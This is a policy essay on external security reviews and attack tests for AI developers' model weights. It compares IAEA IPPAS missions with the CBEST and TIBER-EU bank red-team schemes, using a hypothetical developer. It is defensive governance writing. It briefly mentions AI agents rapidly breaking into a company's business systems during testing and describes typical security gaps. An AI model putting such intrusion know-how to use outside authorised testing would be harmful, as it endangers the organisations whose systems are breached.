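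The works that use the IAEA as a model mostly discuss its standards and safeguards, and several of the criticisms apply mainly to safeguards. For example, software is easy to hide, which would make it hard for an inspector to find a secret AI project, but a reviewer invited by the company can ask where the weights are. The speed of AI development and the role of private companies are more serious problems for peer review.

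### Request and scope

A hypothetical developer called Alder has 1,500 employees and three data centres, two of them rented. It asks a non-profit body funded by all the large developers to review how it protects its models. The reviewing body and the review are also invented.

In the nuclear system, a government requests the review, and the IAEA expects that government to help ensure that the site operator cooperates fully. The host doesn't have to be a state, since the agency has also sent a mission to its own laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. But Alder has no specialist regulator that could order a reluctant department to open its records, so its board has to sign the request, tell every department to cooperate and receive the report directly. The board also commits at the start to two years of reviews, so managers who want to avoid the next visit after a bad result will have to ask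 the board to go back on that commitment.

IPPAS's separate modules are a good model for the scope. Alder's review covers five areas:

| Area | Main question | One way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weight storage | How many complete copies exist, and who can move one? | Search the storage systems for copies missing from the official list |
| Serving systems, which run the model for customers | Could an intruder there reach the full weights? | Trace a customer's request through every system that handles it |
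| Staff access | Who can copy or change the weights, and when does that right end? | Look up a sample of former employees and temporary permissions |
| Suppliers | Which outside companies can reach sensitive systems? | Compare contracts with login records |
| Physical sites | Could someone walk out with a storage drive? | Count the drives and compare the total with the records |

The host of a nuclear review can choose which modules it covers. Giving Alder the same choice would be risky, because an intruder might enter through a supplier's software and reach the stored weights, and Alder might leave out suppliers even if they were its weakest point. The reviewers therefore look briefly at all five areas and examine two in depth, one chosen by Alder and the other by the reviewing body. They also need permission from the owner of the two data centres Alder rents, and Alder should write that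 permission into its next rental contract.

### Reviewers who don't work for a rival

The IAEA deliberately mixes reviewers from countries with different approaches, and a Finnish inspector who learns how a Swiss power plant works can't use that knowledge to compete with it. But in AI, many of the people best qualified to review Alder work for its competitors. Even if they tried hard to keep its secrets, they might be unable to forget a clever training method when they returned to their own jobs.

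Alder's six reviewers therefore include no current employee of another developer. The leader used to run security at a bank. The others are a cloud computing engineer, a specialist in insider threats, a data centre security manager, an expert on software suppliers, and an engineer who left a rival developer 18 months earlier. This team knows less about the newest AI systems than a team of competitors would, but competitors can partly make up for this by helping to write the questions, which requires no access to Alder.

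Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditing. They also want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Alder can reject a reviewer, as an IPPAS host can, but it has to give the reviewing body a reason, so that it can't keep refusing people until it gets a team it likes.

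Reviewers also need background checks, which a private body may not be able to do well. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers wider access to government vetting programmes. Governments could extend that access to reviewers, who may learn more about a company's weaknesses than most of its own staff know.

### Access, findings and repairs

IPPAS hosts decide what to reveal, and the reviewers leave their sensitive notes behind. Alder needs stricter rules because an attacker who learns about a hole in its network could be using it from another continent within the hour. A hole in a reactor's fence is harder to exploit, since the attacker still has to travel there and get past the guards.

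The reviewers therefore work at Alder's offices, on Alder's computers, and take no files home. Only two of the six see the layout of the storage network. The report gives only a number, a severity and a deadline for each weakness, and the details stay in Alder's own system for tracking repairs. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to hand over. This could work for long access logs, but the reviewers should choose the AI's instructions and check some of the original records, because Alder would otherwise control both the evidence and the summary. In 2026 outside evaluators examined some developers' non-public safety evidence, so showing confidential material to outsiders is no longer new to the industry.

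On the third day the reviewers find a complete copy of the weights that is missing from Alder's list. An engineer made it for a test in the spring and forgot to delete it. They also find that 14 people can copy the weights without the second approval that company policy requires, and that a supplier's former employee still has a working login.

Alder has to start fixing these problems before the visit ends. The reviewers tell the head of security about the forgotten copy the same afternoon, and Alder deletes it that evening, after checking whether anyone else has opened it. Canceling the supplier's login takes ten minutes. Adding the second approval takes longer because Alder has to change software its researchers use every day, so the board sets a six-week deadline and names the person responsible.

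Alder's reviewers have few agreed texts to cite, so they mostly compare the company with its own promises. This works well for the second approval, which Alder's policy already required, but badly where Alder has promised too little. If Alder aims to stop only criminals, for example, the reviewers can suggest that it also prepare for foreign intelligence services, but they can't show that it has broken a rule.

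Alder may reject a finding, as the host of a nuclear review may, but the board has to record why. The reviewing body can't fine Alder or close its data centres, so unless an insurer or a regulator gets involved, only the board can press Alder to act on the findings.

### Reviewing systems that change within weeks

An IPPAS mission takes most of a year, which would be too slow for Alder. If Alder replaces its storage software every four months, a report that took nine months would describe software Alder no longer used. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks.

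Alder saves most of the time before the visit, because it has already settled the confidentiality rules, contacts and vetted reviewers for two years and doesn't have to negotiate them for each review. The reviewers spend three working days preparing, ten at Alder and two finishing the report. The total of three weeks is about what the IAEA asks of its own experts. The team returns six months later and begins with the previous findings.

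Six months is still a long gap. Brundage and colleagues propose occasional deep reviews for slow-moving matters such as management and culture, extra reviews after major changes or incidents, and automatic monitoring of settings that change constantly. For Alder, this would mean a short extra visit whenever it moved its weights to a new data centre, and a daily automatic search for unlisted copies. That search would have found the forgotten copy in the spring. Alder should also use the review to find out which automatic checks it lacks.

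### How many reviewers eight companies would need

If eight developers each had two reviews a year, and each review occupied six people for three weeks, the reviews would take 8 × 2 × 6 × 3 = 288 reviewer-weeks a year. A full-time employee works about 46 weeks a year, so this is about six full-time posts. Quarterly reviews would double the total. Keeping the two full reviews and adding two short checks a year, each by three people for one week, would take less reviewer time.

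| Schedule for each developer | Visits a year, all eight | Reviewer-weeks | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full reviews | 16 | 288 | 6.3 |
| Two full reviews and two short checks | 32 | 336 | 7.3 |
| Four full reviews | 32 | 576 | 12.5 |

Even if each post cost $500,000 a year, quarterly reviews would cost the eight companies a little over $6 million combined, a trivial sum for the largest developers. Recruiting reviewers would be harder, since anyone good enough to find Alder's weaknesses could probably earn more by working for Alder. The totals also leave out office staff, background checks and the time the companies' own employees spend answering questions.

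A permanent team of six could do nearly all the half-yearly reviews, but each member would then know the weaknesses of all eight companies, and a spy could learn them all by recruiting one member. The reviewing body could instead borrow 48 people for six weeks a year each and assign six to each company. If every reviewer were equally likely to be a spy, the expected number of times a spy gained inside knowledge of a company would be the same, because both arrangements pair reviewers with companies 48 times. But a single spy would expose one company instead of eight. This is a good reason to borrow reviewers, although the reviewing body would have to vet eight times as many people.

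Borrowed reviewers would also return to jobs where they could use what they had learned about good security. But each would see only one developer, so a small permanent staff would have to compile the common problems, with the details removed. Reviewers should change companies after a few years, since people who keep visiting the same company may stop noticing its faults.

### How banks undergo attack tests

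Alder's reviewers ask questions and inspect records, but they don't try to steal the weights. Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union have specialists attack banks roughly as real criminals or foreign spies would, while most of the banks' staff don't know about the test.

Britain has used its scheme, CBEST, since 2014. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes how it works. A regulator normally asks a bank, insurer or other important financial firm to take part. A firm can also volunteer, and a test may follow an incident. The firm forms a small control group of senior people, who are the only employees allowed to know about the test. They give the project a code name that doesn't hint at the firm's identity.

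The regulator chooses which of the firm's services the test should cover, such as payments, and the control group proposes which of the computer systems behind them to test. The firm then hires two accredited suppliers. One studies who might attack the firm and what they could find out about it, then writes realistic attack scenarios. The other carries them out, normally on the live systems that customers use. If the testers get stuck, the control group can help them past one barrier so that they can test the next, because real attackers may have months to prepare.

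The testers also assess how well the firm noticed and responded to them. Before the regulator sees the reports, the firm removes personal details and technical information such as system names and network addresses. The regulator discusses a repair plan with the firm and follows its progress, but doesn't give the firm a pass or fail. A project takes nine to twelve months on average, including about 14 weeks to plan, carry out and review the attacks.

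The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of cheating, for example by warning its security staff or leaving a weak system out of the test. The firm must report testers who manipulate the results. These duties are worth copying because inspectors at Y-12 discovered only by chance that the guards' test had leaked.

The EU's version is TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018, according to its *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025). The law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025) explains that the most significant banks must now undergo such a test at least every three years.

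The current rules, in the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), require the attacks to last at least 12 weeks. The defenders then learn about the test, write their own account of what they saw and go through the attack step by step with the testers. If the testers spent nine days in a system before an alarm went off, both sides can work out which earlier signs the defenders missed. They can also try variations that there was no time for during the test.

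A test manager from the public authority follows the test from the beginning and can declare it invalid if someone compromises its secrecy. The ECB strongly encourages authorities not to give this job to people who also supervise the bank, which should make the bank more willing to learn from a bad result. At the end, the authority signs an attestation listing the dates, the functions tested and how long the attacks lasted. Other EU authorities can accept the attestation instead of requiring another test.

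### What the banks' results show

Until 2023, regulators shared CBEST results only with participating firms, according to the law firm Linklaters (2023). They now publish the main lessons each year without naming the firms. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests, in which the attackers' tactics succeeded 469 times, an average of about 36 per test.

Many of the weaknesses were basic. Employees kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders. Firms had not installed security updates, or had given people more access than they needed. Some help desks did little to verify callers' identities. Alarms were badly adjusted, so security staff missed the early stages of an attack. Yet the same firms rated their own work on tracking attackers above their targets, so a firm may well know a great deal about foreign hackers and still neglect basic security.

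The previous year's report also found continuing gaps in basic defences, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* (2024). This is discouraging after ten years of testing, but it doesn't prove that the tests fail, because the regulators may have tested different firms each year and the firms tested earlier may have improved. The regulators have not published what share of weaknesses firms repaired or how individual firms performed in successive tests. The count of 469 can't show a trend either, because 2025 was the first year the report analysed tactics this way.

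The results show that attack tests find problems that remain despite ordinary supervision. The firms tested were important and had regulators, security departments and plenty of money. AI developers have grown much faster and have less experience of outside inspection, so testers would probably find at least as many weaknesses there.

A commentator quoted by Professional Security called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and argued that firms also need automatic testing and continuous monitoring of repairs. The ECB calls its own tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments". The British regulators want firms to change testers between tests, because different testers use different methods. A firm that hires the same testers each time might learn to stop only those testers.

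### Whether attack tests suit AI developers better

An attack test would suit Alder better than an IPPAS mission in several ways. Thieves are most likely to reach Alder's weights through a network, and they can try many times. The most common attackers in the 2025 CBEST scenarios were capable state groups, organised criminals and malicious insiders, who are also the main threats to AI developers. Accredited testing companies could supply most of the staff, so Alder would need fewer people from rival developers.

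| | IPPAS | CBEST | TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts it** | The host government | Usually a regulator | An authority or a volunteer |
| **Main method** | Interviews, documents and site visits | Secret attacks on live systems | Secret attacks on live systems, then a joint replay |
| **Who receives the results** | The host, with a copy for the IAEA | The firm and its regulators | The firm and the test authority, sometimes other authorities |
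| **What follows** | Advice that the host may ignore | A repair plan that the regulator follows | A repair plan and an attestation |

The test would also show whether Alder's defences can stop a theft, which IPPAS reviewers often can't judge at a nuclear site. The testers should try to steal a harmless file as large as the real weights, because a tester who obtained the real ones would create the danger the test was meant to prevent.

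Speed would still be a problem. A test that takes most of a year to arrange and complete is no faster than an IPPAS mission, and three years between tests would be far too long. Alder could save time by keeping approved testers under contract. AI agents could probably shorten the attacks too, as Cathedral's quick entry into Anthropic's business systems suggests, but a person would need to be able to stop the agents at any moment.

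Attack tests need more staff than interviews. If four testers spent 12 weeks at each of the eight developers once a year, they would need 384 working weeks, or about eight full-time posts, which is more than all the half-yearly reviews combined.

Attack tests can also miss a lot. Testers who get in through the help desk may never try the data centre doors, and the test won't show whether Alder vets its staff properly or reads its suppliers' contracts. Alder's reviewers found the forgotten copy by comparing a list with the storage systems, which an attacker might not have thought to do. So it would make sense for Alder to have two reviews and one attack test a year, and to give the reviewers a summary of how the testers got in.

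The hardest part to copy is the regulator. Alder could hire good testers, since the ECB's framework is open to companies outside finance. But no public official could declare the test invalid if Alder's head of security warned the staff in advance, and no supervisor would ask why if Alder ignored the repair plan. A government AI institute could fill part of this gap, even if it had no power to issue fines, by providing a test manager. The manager would learn whether the test had been fair and could refuse to sign the attestation if it had not.
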